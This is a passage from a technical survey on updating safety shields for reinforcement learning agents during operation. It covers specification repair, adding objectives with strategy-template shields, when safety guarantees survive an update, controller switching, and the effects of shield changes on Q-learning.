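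The two algorithms with safety constraints also succeeded in every test episode, but they earned only about 20 points. They avoided running out of oxygen by becoming very cautious.

Success in *Seaquest* means only that the submarine never runs out of oxygen. The specification also contains four goals for the submarine to keep rescuing divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. The repair deleted the two deepest goals. According to the specification, the faster rate of oxygen use never ends once it has begun, so the 34-step trip to depth 68 and back uses more oxygen than a full tank holds. The deletion is justified, but the success score would have been 1.00 even if the repair had deleted all four goals.

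The program also had more information about the faster rate than the agent did. The full specification already contains a variable for it and a rule that oxygen then falls by 2 units per step, so the program did not have to discover the rate. A separate assumption for each oxygen level rules out the faster rate beginning there, and the repair deleted the assumption for the level where it did begin. If oxygen had fallen by 3 units per step, the learner would have had to change the rule for oxygen use, which is a harder problem.

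Because the repair changes so little, it protects the submarine only against the failure just observed. The new specification still assumes that the faster rate cannot begin at 40 units. If the faster rate did begin there in a later episode, the repaired shield could already have let the submarine go too deep to return.

No agent in either experiment encountered a violation during training. The results therefore show that a trained policy can continue under a repaired shield, but not how repairs affect an agent that is still learning.

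### Who should approve a weaker guarantee

Georgescu and colleagues designed the repair to run automatically, and they argue that people can trust it because its changes are small and readable. For *Seaquest*, the program prints the failed assumption, the state of the submarine, the result of the realizability test and the two deleted goals. An engineer can read this record and check the oxygen arithmetic, which would be much harder with a neural network. But the new shield takes effect whether or not anyone has read the record.

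The repairs are also sometimes larger than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show this with a controller that gives two devices access to a shared data connection. The specification assumes that the connection is never locked, and guarantees that no device gets access during a lock. When a lock occurs, the procedure of Buckworth and colleagues deletes both the assumption and this guarantee. The controller may then grant access to a locked connection.

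Assuming that the connection always becomes available again would have been enough to allow the lock and keep every guarantee. The earlier procedure could not express this assumption. It could express another that also kept every guarantee, but it stopped searching before finding it.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel therefore search through many possible repairs. If two repairs have the same assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees. If the guarantees are the same, they prefer the one with stronger assumptions, which stays closer to the original description of the environment. They argue that weakening an assumption too far after one observation could force the program to give up more guarantees after the next. But stronger assumptions also leave a shield unprepared for more surprises, as the submarine example shows.

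These preferences cannot settle the conflict in the mine, because one repair keeps the full rule about water, the other keeps the full rule about methane, and neither set of guarantees is stronger than the other. One of the repairs risks an explosion, but a reader can tell this only from the names of the sensors and the pump, not from the logic of the formulas. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel conclude that the program should keep both repairs and leave the choice to a "domain-aware stakeholder".

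For the mine pump, their search examined 3,762 realizable and 809 unrealizable specifications and merged the best ones into a single repair. They report that this repair keeps all the original guarantees, so nobody has to choose between them. But no pump setting can satisfy both guarantees when the alarms coincide, so the repair is realizable only if it assumes that the controller can act to prevent the alarms from coinciding again. Someone who knows the mine would have to judge whether this is true, and that judgment matters as much for safety as the choice between the guarantees.

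The search is too slow to use while the system is running. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee, which would also give people time to review the repairs. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a related method that builds controllers to tolerate a limited number of violations from the start. If tolerating some violations means not tolerating others, the method presents the best combinations to the person writing the specification.

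If an unforeseen failure occurs during operation, the program could ask a person for help. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier robotics method that relaxes assumptions automatically but asks the user for help if the result is unrealizable. Their method keeps the robot's goals and looks for new actions that would make them achievable. In one test, a robot had to move a block onto a table before it could pick up a cup, but a stone appeared in the spot it needed. The program took 16 seconds to find a new action, putting the block where the stone had been, and another 1.1 seconds to compute a new strategy. If it finds no suitable action, it stops and tells the user. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after similar failures.

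There may be no new action to find, or no time to wait for approval. The mine might have no ventilation fan to remove the methane, and the water can reach its maximum in four steps. Engineers could decide beforehand which guarantees the program may weaken without approval. Dropping a distant diver in *Seaquest* reduces the reward somewhat, so automatic approval seems reasonable there. In the mine, engineers could forbid any repair that lets the pump run in methane, and the program could then install the other repair immediately.

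## Adding new objectives to a shield in operation

Repairing the mine pump's specification meant weakening rules that had become impossible to keep. Operators may also want to add to a specification that works well, for example by telling a warehouse robot to keep returning to its charger. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields" (STARs), which accept such objectives while the robot is running.

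Repeatedly returning to the charger is a liveness property. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues keep such goals achievable but let the agent put them off forever. A STARs shield keeps raising the probability of actions that advance the goal until the agent takes one.

### Three kinds of rule

A strategy fixes what the robot does in every situation, so it may be useless once the task changes. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, instead compute a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning strategies at once. It contains three kinds of rule:

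- **Unsafe actions**, which the robot must never take, such as driving into a shelf.
- **Co-live actions**, which the robot must eventually stop taking. If it has to leave the loading bay for good at some point, the steps back into the bay are co-live.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions. If the robot keeps returning to the cells where a group's actions start, it must keep taking actions from that group.

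The algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal. The first group contains the steps into the goal cells, the next contains the steps into the cells where the first group starts, and so on. In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy.

For a safety objective, the template covers every winning strategy. For a liveness objective, it can leave some out.

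### How counters change the robot's choices

Suppose a robot works in a row of three cells, with a packing station on the left, a hall in the middle and a charger on the right. It earns a reward for every step it spends at the packing station. Its policy is to wait there with probability 90% and move to the hall with probability 10%. The new objective is to keep visiting the charger, so the step from the packing station to the hall belongs to a live group.

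The shield counts how often the robot has been in a group's starting cells since it last took an action from the group. For a co-live action, it counts how often the robot has taken the action. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield first computes

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

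where $c_a$ and $c_H$ are the counters and $\gamma$ is the enforcement parameter. It then replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

The table shows the probability that the robot moves to the hall after it has waited a certain number of times.

| Waits so far | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 |
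|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 40% | 85% |

Without a shield, the robot waits 9 times on average before it leaves. With $\gamma = 0.01$ it waits about 6 times, and with $\gamma = 0.1$ about 3 times. The threshold rules out endless waiting. With $\theta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of waiting drops to the threshold after 170 waits, and the robot must then move.

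Co-live actions become less likely with each use, and their counters never reset. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the robot can take such an action at most 10 times, however much its policy favours it.

Operators can change $\gamma$ at any time, for example by raising it when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough $\gamma$ keeps the average reward as close as desired to that of the unshielded policy, if the robot can achieve the objective from every state and can always get from any state to any other.

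### What the shield guarantees

If the robot starts in the winning region, it achieves the objective either surely, which means on every possible run, or almost surely, which means with probability 1. Suppose the hall is slippery and a step towards the charger sometimes fails. The robot could slip every time, so it can't reach the charger surely. But endless slipping has probability 0, so it can reach the charger almost surely. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) provides the templates for the almost-sure guarantee. Both guarantees require the graph of the MDP but not its probabilities.

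Templates are hard to extend to objectives that must be met with a minimum probability, such as 95%. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) explains that the effect of one decision on the total probability depends on later decisions and on chance. The two-room example from Heck and colleagues shows the same difficulty.

### Combining two templates

When a new objective arrives, the program computes a template for that objective alone, on the same graph. It then merges the new rules with the old ones and keeps only the states that are winning for each objective separately.

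The merged rules can conflict. Every action in a state may be unsafe or co-live, or a live group may require an action that another rule forbids. If the program finds such conflicts, it also requires the robot to eventually stop visiting those states, and recomputes all the templates. If it finds none, the merged template is winning from every state that was winning for both objectives separately.

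This procedure can miss solutions because the templates leave out some winning strategies. Suppose a robot must either keep returning to its charger or eventually park in the bay for good, and the template for this objective requires it to keep returning to the charger. An operator then adds the objective that the robot must eventually stop using the charger. Parking would satisfy both objectives, but the template excludes it, so the program finds a conflict. In a similar example by Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, the algorithm reports that no state is winning, although every state is.

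Such cases seem to be rare. The researchers tested the algorithm on more than 1,400 games with randomly generated objectives and report that it always found the full winning region. When they added the objectives one at a time, the algorithm took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for a complete method that solved the game again after each addition. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots that move simultaneously, where it is still incomplete.

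The definition of the counters also affects how suddenly a new objective takes effect. Taken literally, it makes the counters include steps from before the objective existed. If an operator adds the rule that the robot must eventually stop using a door it has already used hundreds of times, the shield may block the door immediately. If the new counters started at zero, the shield would phase the door out instead.

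### Two achievable goals that exclude each other

Anand and colleagues state that their theorems still apply after an update if the run is at that time in the combined winning region of all objectives, which is the set of states from which the robot can achieve all of them together. This region can be smaller than the set of states from which the robot can achieve each objective separately.

Suppose the warehouse has a lower floor, as in the plan below. The robot can travel both ways along the lines but only one way along the arrows, and it can wait in any cell.

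```
packing 1 ──── hall ──── charger 1
                │
                ↓
packing 2 ←─ landing ─→ charger 2
```

The robot's first objective is to keep visiting a packing station. It can do this from every cell except charger 2, so the shield allows it to go down to the landing. While it is there, an operator adds the objective of keeping the battery charged by repeatedly visiting a charger. The robot could achieve this second objective from every cell except packing 2.

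From the landing, however, the robot cannot achieve both objectives, because it can never charge if it goes left and can never pack if it goes right. The combined winning region contains only the three upper cells. The program detects the conflict because each template forbids the step that the other requires, and the new shield blocks the way down from the hall. This block would have been enough if the operator had added the objective one step earlier, while the robot was still in the hall.

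As with a repaired specification, the program can first check whether the robot's current state is in the new winning region. If it isn't, the program can keep the old shield, which still guarantees the packing objective. But because the algorithm is incomplete, the robot may be able to achieve both objectives even from a state outside the computed region.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, use such a handover for robots that discover obstacles as they move. They compute a shield for each possible obstacle beforehand. During operation, the program combines the shields for the obstacles in view and removes any action that could lead to a dead end. Until the program finds a new shield that covers the robot's position, the current one keeps the robot inside the area it has already observed, so the robot is safe however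 long the handover takes. On the landing, waiting would not help, because the robot can never get back to the hall.

### Robots that can retrace their steps

Anand and colleagues reply that robots can usually undo their movements. If a robot can drive back the way it came, it can reach every relevant place from every safe state. They suggest fixing the safety rules beforehand and adding only liveness goals during operation, so the combined winning region would never shrink.

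This argument is sound for goals that require repeated visits. If the robot can reach both a packing station and a charger from every safe state, it can alternate between them forever. But it fails in several other situations:

- **Irreversible moves.** A robot that drives down a one-way ramp, drops a parcel or pours out a liquid cannot retrace its steps.
- **Limited supplies.** Driving back does not restore the battery charge used on the way. A model can include the charge in its states, but the robot then cannot return to every earlier state. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends templates to energy levels and describes how to update them when new objectives arrive.
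- **Permanent goals.** "Eventually park in the bay for good" and "keep returning to the charger" are both liveness properties. A robot may be able to achieve either from anywhere, but it can never achieve both.
- **New safety rules.** A hazard that a person points out during operation can make the robot's current position unsafe.

The third case matters because the prototype also lets users add cells that the robot must eventually stop visiting. If one of these cells lies on the only route to a goal, the two objectives conflict even though the robot can reverse every move.

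### When an action stops working

Actions can also become unavailable during operation, for example because a motor fails. If the fault is permanent, the program marks the failed actions as unsafe and checks the template for conflicts. If it finds none, every winning state is still winning without those actions, so the robot can continue from its current state.

If there is a conflict, the program removes the failed actions from the graph and computes a new template. This finds a winning strategy from every state that still has one, but the robot may no longer be in such a state. For example, if the step from the landing to packing 2 fails while the robot is on the landing, no shield can get it to a packing station.

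When an occasional fault makes an action unavailable, the shield skips it and takes another permitted action until the fault clears. The robot still achieves its objective if every state has at least one reliable action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and if each unreliable action keeps becoming available when the robot is where it can use it.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck disabled randomly chosen actions in more than 200 games. Most games had no conflict even with 30% of the actions disabled, and the conflicts that did occur involved few states. Real faults may be harder to work around, since a broken steering motor can prevent a robot from turning left in every cell.

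### What the experiments measured

The main experiments used 383 randomly generated grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. In each grid, the researchers computed a policy that maximised the average reward, then shielded it so that the robot would also keep visiting a goal region. Each robot took 100,000 steps from a random starting position. The rewards were far from the goal region in 189 grids and close to it in 194.

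Raising $\gamma$ increased visits and reduced reward, and both effects were stronger when the rewards were far away. Anand and colleagues also tested a simple alternative that made the policy more random, so that the robot would eventually reach the goal region by chance. At similar levels of reward, robots with the STARs shield visited the goal region much more often than robots with the more random policy.

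These results show that $\gamma$ works as intended, but not whether updates are safe. The researchers changed objectives in some of the grids, but only in ways that could not shrink the winning region, so no robot could end up in the same position as the one on the landing.

In a test with the cooking game *Overcooked*, the models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield for the larger ones took about an hour. The researchers describe this as a computation done once, before deployment. If a new objective required a similar computation during operation, the robot could leave the combined winning region before the new shield was ready.

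In the remaining experiment, the researchers trained a policy to land a simulated lunar lander safely anywhere, then placed a helipad at a random position and added the objective of landing on it. In 200 trials, the unshielded lander reached the helipad 10.5% of the time. A shield that only prevented the lander from leaving the area or landing elsewhere raised this to 31%, and the STARs shield raised it to 87%.

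The lander could therefore pursue an objective it had not been trained on. However, the theorem does not cover this case, because the shield's model was a 60 by 60 grid of positions in which every action moves the lander by one cell, while the real state has eight dimensions, including speed and tilt. With an accurate model, the theorem would rule out the failures that occurred in 13% of trials.

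### Using the method during training

In all these experiments, the researchers computed or trained the policy first and added the shield afterwards. In a longer version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain that shielding during training ties the policy to one specification, so any change to the system or the specification requires computing a new policy. Adding the shield after training often means recomputing only the shield.

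The proof that the shield achieves its objective allows the policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, so it should cover an agent that is still learning, as long as every action keeps some probability. But the proof concerns a single endless run, and training usually consists of short episodes. In the packing example, the robot could wait up to 170 times before the shield forced it to leave, so an episode of 100 steps could end without a visit to the charger. To prevent this, the designers would need a higher $\gamma$, counters that carry over between episodes, or a deadline in place of the liveness goal.

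The agent would also need to observe the counters. Otherwise, the same proposed action in the same cell could lead to different results for reasons the agent cannot detect. The theorem about average reward would need a new proof, because it compares the shielded policy with a fixed policy.

Anand and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent trains under an ordinary shield that keeps it in the winning region, and the designers add liveness goals once training is over. This would protect the agent while it learns, but the designers still couldn't add new objectives during training.

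## When an earlier guarantee survives an update

A fixed shield's guarantee depends on the agent starting inside the shield's winning region. A new shield has its own winning region, and at the switch the agent may be in any state the old shield allowed, possibly one outside the new region.

The guarantee carries over only if the program installs the new shield while the agent is inside the new region and the new model is correct. If the rule refers to past events, the new shield also needs a record of them.

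### Regions that only grow

Let $W_1, W_2, \dots$ be the winning regions of the successive shields. If each region contains the one before ($W_1 \subseteq W_2 \subseteq \dots$), no update can leave the agent without a safe action. The agent starts in $W_1$, and the first shield keeps it there until the first update. The agent is then also in $W_2$, so the second shield has an allowed action and keeps the agent in $W_2$ until the next update. The same argument applies to every later update, and the updates can happen at any step.

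Let $E$ be the set of moves that the model allows the environment, and $B$ the set of runs that the specification forbids. Suppose an update replaces them with $E' \subseteq E$ and $B' \subseteq B$. From any state in the old region, some strategy avoids $B$ whatever the environment does within $E$. The same strategy works under the new shield because the update adds no environment moves or forbidden runs. The new region therefore contains every state in the old one.

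Tighter bounds remove moves from $E$, and weaker guarantees remove runs from $B$, so neither change can shrink the region. Once a weaker guarantee takes effect, however, only that guarantee is certain to hold.

Weaker assumptions add moves to $E$, and new objectives or hazards add runs to $B$. By the same argument in reverse, these updates can shrink the region but never enlarge it. Losing an action, for example if a motor fails, has the same effect. A specification repair can weaken both assumptions and guarantees, and Georgescu and colleagues state that their repair for *Seaquest* shrinks the region.

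Whether an update relaxes or tightens a shield often depends on the initial assumptions about what has not yet been measured. The train's shield is first built for the weakest possible brakes, so measurements can only relax it. The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues treats untried actions as safe, so discovering a danger tightens it, possibly when the agent is already too close to avoid that danger.

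A similar argument applies to shields with risk budgets, such as those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In state $s$, the agent's remaining budget must be at least $\beta(s)$, the lowest risk it can guarantee under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the program only narrows the intervals, $\beta(s)$ cannot rise, so a sufficient budget stays sufficient. The program could then update the shield even in the middle of an episode. The probability of a violation in that episode would be at most the starting budget plus the probability that an interval is ever wrong. If the intervals can widen, $\beta(s)$ may rise above the remaining budget, leaving the agent with no allowed choice.

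When a region may shrink, the program has to check whether the new region contains the current state. The check is only a lookup, but the program must compute the new region first. The shields of Corsi and colleagues avoid most of this delay by preparing for every combination of safe sets from a list the designers declare in advance. Ten such sets give up to 1,024 combinations. But even an instant change to a stricter combination can exclude the agent's current state.

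### A region computed from a wrong model

If the new model is wrong, the agent can be inside the computed safe region and still be unable to avoid an unsafe state. Updates that enlarge the region are then especially dangerous. Suppose the program overestimates how hard the train can brake. After the update, the agent still has many allowed actions, but some of them lead to states from which the train can't stop in time.

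The program must therefore also limit the total chance of error over all updates. If it does, and the regions never shrink, the guarantee covers the whole run, as it does in Feng and colleagues' work.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes experiments that varied a system's mass and braking force. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated collisions across the whole range. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak and gave the agent more freedom when they were strong. The correction for weak brakes shrinks the safe region, so it could still come too late for a system already moving fast.

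### What the new shield has to remember

Some rules depend on what happened before they took effect. Suppose the water tank's first shield enforces only the limits on the water level, so the valve may open or close at any time. The valve opens in second 10 and is still open in second 11. An operator then adds the rule that the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. The new rule first applies to the decision for second 12.

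The old shield did not record when the valve last changed, so someone has to choose the new automaton's starting value. The table shows the result of each choice. Its last column gives the highest level, in whole litres, from which the new shield can keep both rules, given that an open valve can add 2 litres per second and the level must stay below 100.

| Starting record | Valve may close from | Highest winning level |
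|---|---|---|
| no recent change | second 12 | 99 |
| open for two seconds (the truth) | second 13 | 97 |
| open for one second (the worst case) | second 14 | 95 |

If the record shows no recent change, the valve may close after only two seconds, which is what the operator wanted to prevent. The worst-case record prevents this but keeps the valve open a second longer than necessary. It also makes levels 96 and 97 look lost when they are not.

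At level 98, the state is lost under the new rules, because the tank may reach 100 litres if the valve stays open, and closing the valve would break the new rule. The old shield could have allowed this state, for example by letting the valve open at level 94. The check of the current state therefore has to include the record as well as the water level.

The program can give the new automaton the right record by feeding it a log of past events before the automaton takes over. For the valve, the last three seconds of the log are enough. A rule such as "never enter the kitchen after visiting the workshop" may require the whole log.

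A log is useful only if it contains the relevant events. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2019) discusses a hospital's cancer treatment process, in which a doctor prescribes medicine and signs the prescription before a nurse gives it. A new rule forbids the doctor to prescribe while new test results are waiting to be examined, but the old process never recorded when results arrived. Assuming that none had arrived would put patients at risk, so the paper recommends assuming that some may be waiting.

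An update can also leave an obligation under the old rules unfinished. If a system must eventually answer every request, the update may arrive between a request and its answer. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) requires the new system to follow its own rules and also complete any obligations left open by the old one. The old rules can create no further obligations after the switch. A monitor running alongside the old system tracks which obligations are still open. Under this definition, if an operator removed the three-second rule one second after the valve had moved, the valve would still have to complete its three seconds.

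Finkbeiner and colleagues tested 21 updates between pairs of specifications. In 17 of them, a new system could take over at any time, but in the other four it could do so only from some of the monitor's states. One of those four updates concerned a program that gives clients access to a shared resource in turn. The new rules allowed access only on request, so they could forbid a grant that the old system still had to make.

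### Computing the switch

If the current state is outside the new region, the program may be able to bring the agent inside first. Earlier automatic methods relied on the running system to reach a safe state by itself, which Nahabedian and colleagues call a very strong assumption in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers*. The same group's *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) presents a way to compute a controller that guides the system to such a state and then makes the switch.

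The method needs the old rules, the new rules and a separate transition requirement for the time in between. It also needs a mapping from the states of the old environment model to those of the new one. The controller decides when to stop following the old rules and when to start following the new ones. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, summarise what it must satisfy. Leaving out changes to the system's hardware and software, the conditions are:

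- $\varphi_{\text{old}}\; W\; \text{stop}$: the old rules hold until the controller drops them. ($W$ is a weaker "until", which doesn't require the controller ever to drop them.)
- $G(\text{start} \rightarrow \varphi_{\text{new}})$: the new rules hold from the moment the controller adopts them.
- $G(\text{swap} \rightarrow (F\,\text{stop} \wedge F\,\text{start}))$: once the new controller is installed, it must eventually do both.
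- $\Theta$: the transition requirement holds.

A common choice for $\Theta$ is to require that at least one of the two sets of rules applies at every step. The solution has to work from every state the old controller could be in, because the system keeps running during the computation and nobody knows what state it will be in when the computation ends.

This would save the tank at level 98. The controller keeps the old rules for one more second and closes the valve in second 12. It adopts the new rules from second 13, with a record that the valve has been closed for one second. The tank doesn't overflow, but the valve changes position early once. The operator could forbid this early change in $\Theta$, but then no controller could handle level 98, and the program would report that the update has no solution.

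Sometimes no state satisfies both the old rules and the new ones. Zudaire and colleagues describe a drone that patrols the left column of a small grid while the right column is a no-fly zone. The new mission swaps the two columns. The drone can't cross without breaking one set of rules, so the usual transition requirement has no solution. Zudaire and colleagues replace that requirement with one that lets the drone drop the old rules early but confines it to the bottom row until it adopts the new ones.

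Omitting the transition requirement is dangerous. When Nahabedian and colleagues omitted it for the hospital, the computed process could drop the old rules, let a nurse give medicine without a signed prescription, and only then adopt the new rules. Their requirement allows only one activity between the two sets of rules, examining the tests, which neither the old nor the new process would normally allow at that point.

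The hospital's controller is already similar to a shield, because it offers the staff as many activities as the rules permit and lets them choose. A shield for a learning agent would also have to make the agent move towards the new region, since the agent may have no reason to go there. If only the rule changes and the model is right, the program can work backwards from the states that are safe under both rules:

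$$T_0 = W_{\text{old}} \cap W_{\text{new}}$$

$$T_{i+1} = T_i \cup \{\, g \in W_{\text{old}} : \text{for every observation } l, \text{ some action } a \text{ has } \delta(g,l,a) \in T_i \,\}$$

The set $T_i$ contains the positions from which the shield can complete the switch within $i$ steps without breaking the old rule. In a position in $T_i$ but not in $T_{i-1}$, the shield would allow only actions that lead into $T_{i-1}$. If the agent's position is in none of these sets, the shield can't guarantee a switch under the usual transition requirement.

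### Waiting, resetting, pausing and falling back

The simplest way to handle a shrinking region is to keep the old shield until the agent reaches a state in the new one. This works if the old shield still protects the agent in the meantime, as it does when an operator adds an objective. It doesn't work if the model was wrong, because the submarine that uses oxygen twice as fast as expected is in more danger the longer it follows its old shield. Waiting also fails if the agent can't reach the new region, as with the warehouse robot on the landing.

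In a simulator, the program can install the new shield between episodes. The agent then returns to a known starting state, so the new shield only needs to be able to enforce its rules from that state, which realizability guarantees for a repaired specification. A record of past events can usually start empty too. But the current episode has to finish under the old shield, which may already be known to be wrong, and many real systems have no episodes. Nobody can reset a mine to its original water level, for example. Resetting a robot's position also doesn't restore its worn brakes.

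A pause gives the program time to compute the new shield. The pause is safe only if the system can stay where it is, whatever the environment does, and if that place is safe under both the old and the new rules. A wheeled robot on an empty floor can often pause safely, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and in the mine the water keeps rising while the pump's controller is paused.

A fallback action, such as full braking, is one that the designers showed to be safe before the update. It can also allow a pause, because a stopped train can wait for its new shield. But the fallback must also be safe under the new model. Worn brakes may no longer stop the train in time, and when both alarms sound in the mine, neither pump setting satisfies the original rules. The drone software of Zudaire and colleagues includes a preset fallback controller for events that the current controller doesn't expect.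 But a proof based on a model can't show that the fallback is safe for events outside that model.

### What a changing shield does to learning

Even if every switch is safe, the agent may learn badly. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why a fixed shield does not disturb the usual convergence results. The environment and the shield together form one MDP, whose states record the state of both and whose actions are those the shield allows. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one. For this to hold, the learner generally has to observe the shield's state. If a post-shield chooses replacement actions itself, its choice probabilities must also stay constant over time.

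An update changes this MDP. In Q-learning, for example, the agent adjusts its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term reward after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_k(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $s'$ is the next state, and $A_k(s')$ is the set of actions that the $k$-th shield allows in $s'$. When the shield changes, the maximum is taken over a different set, so the values that the agent is trying to learn also change.

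If the updates stop after a finite number, Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee still applies. Q-learning converges from any starting estimates if the agent keeps trying every allowed action in every state and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Both conditions still hold if we count only the steps after the last update. The estimates at that point become the starting estimates, and the agent learns the best policy that the last shield allows.

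This result does not cover how long learning takes. It also requires exploration to continue after the last update, but training programs often reduce exploration over time. It does not ensure a high reward, because the last shield may still be too cautious. For neural networks, there is generally no such convergence result even with a fixed shield.

In a finite MDP, updates that only enlarge the region can have an effect at most $|S||A|$ times, because each effective update allows at least one more action in some state. A shield with re-estimated probabilities and a fixed risk threshold can also stop changing. If the estimated risks converge, each one eventually stays on the same side of the threshold, unless the true risk equals the threshold exactly. In that case, the shield might keep switching between allowing and blocking the action forever. The estimates converge only if the agent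 keeps collecting data on blocked actions too, which may be unsafe.

If the environment never stops changing, there may be no single best policy to converge to, and the agent can only try to keep up. Shrinking step sizes make it harder to keep up because each new result changes the estimate less. Suppose the agent has averaged 1,000 results of 10 for an action, and the action is now worth 0. After 20 more tries, the average is still 9.8. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate would fall to 1.2, but it would also keep fluctuating with every random result.

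Another solution is to let the agent observe whatever changes in the shield. Feng and colleagues give their agents the current bounds as inputs. If the way the bounds change is fixed, the agent faces a single unchanging problem with a larger state. This is less practical for a shield computed from transition counts, because the agent would have to observe all the counts. These keep growing, so it would never see the same combination twice.

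After an update, the agent may have no useful estimate for a newly allowed action. If the shield has blocked the action from the start, $Q(s,a)$ still has its initial value. Suppose that value is 0 and the estimate for another action in the same state is 5. The agent will then try the new action only when it chooses at random. If it does so 5% of the time and has four actions to choose from, it will try the new action about once every 80 visits to the state.

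Sometimes the agent has an estimate for an action, but the estimate is misleading. If the program penalized the agent for proposing an action that an earlier shield blocked, the action's estimate still includes those penalties. If the program instead credited the blocked action with the reward for its replacement, the estimate for "accelerate" may reflect what happened when the shield made the train brake.

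Estimates for other actions can also be out of date. Suppose a robot has learned that a corridor leads to a door with a large reward behind it, and the new shield blocks the door. The robot will keep entering the corridor until the lower value has spread back from the door, which in basic Q-learning takes at least one visit for each step along the corridor. This may contribute to the temporary fall in reward that Brorholt and colleagues saw after their first update.

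The experiments with different masses and braking forces also tested fine-tuning or retraining the agent after correcting its shield. Both methods improved the reward and the rate of reaching the goal in some settings, but made little difference in others.

### The methods compared

The third column of the table shows how an update can change what the shield permits. The last column shows whether the experiments updated the shield while an agent was learning.

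| Method | What changes | Permitted behaviour | What is proved | Tested during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waga and colleagues | automaton learned from runs | grows or shrinks | safety in the limit, if the agent keeps trying every allowed action | yes |
| Tappler and colleagues | learned MDP | grows or shrinks | the model converges with unlimited data | yes |
| Bethell and colleagues | strictness of a learned test | grows or shrinks | a bound on misjudging one situation, under strong assumptions | yes |
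| Brorholt and colleagues | transition probabilities | grows or shrinks | the estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action | yes |
| Pranger and colleagues | probabilities and longest queue in the model | grows or shrinks | the shield is optimal for the current estimates | no, fixed-time traffic lights |
| Heck and colleagues | permitted choices, updated between episodes | grows | risk per episode stays within the limit, if the probabilities are exact | no, greedy and random agents |
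| Feng and colleagues | bounds on unknown quantities | grows | no violation in the whole run, with a chosen probability | yes |
| Fisac and colleagues | bounds on the disturbance | grows or shrinks | safety if the old bounds hold all along a suitable contour | yes, in individual flights |
| Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues | safety margin and motion model | grows or shrinks | no safety guarantee | yes |
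| Santos and colleagues | hazards described in words | shrinks | no guarantee that the marked region is correct | no, a path planner |
| Agrawal and colleagues | hazard shown in an image | grows or shrinks | a limit on the rate of missed hazards, for similar examples | no |
| Georgescu and colleagues | assumptions and guarantees | grows or shrinks | the new rules are achievable from their initial states | no, repairs occurred only in tests |
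| Anand and colleagues | added objectives | shrinks | all objectives are met if the current state is in the combined region | no, policies computed or trained beforehand |
| *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* | old rules replaced by new ones | grows or shrinks | a correct switch from every state of the old controller, if a solution exists | no learning agent |
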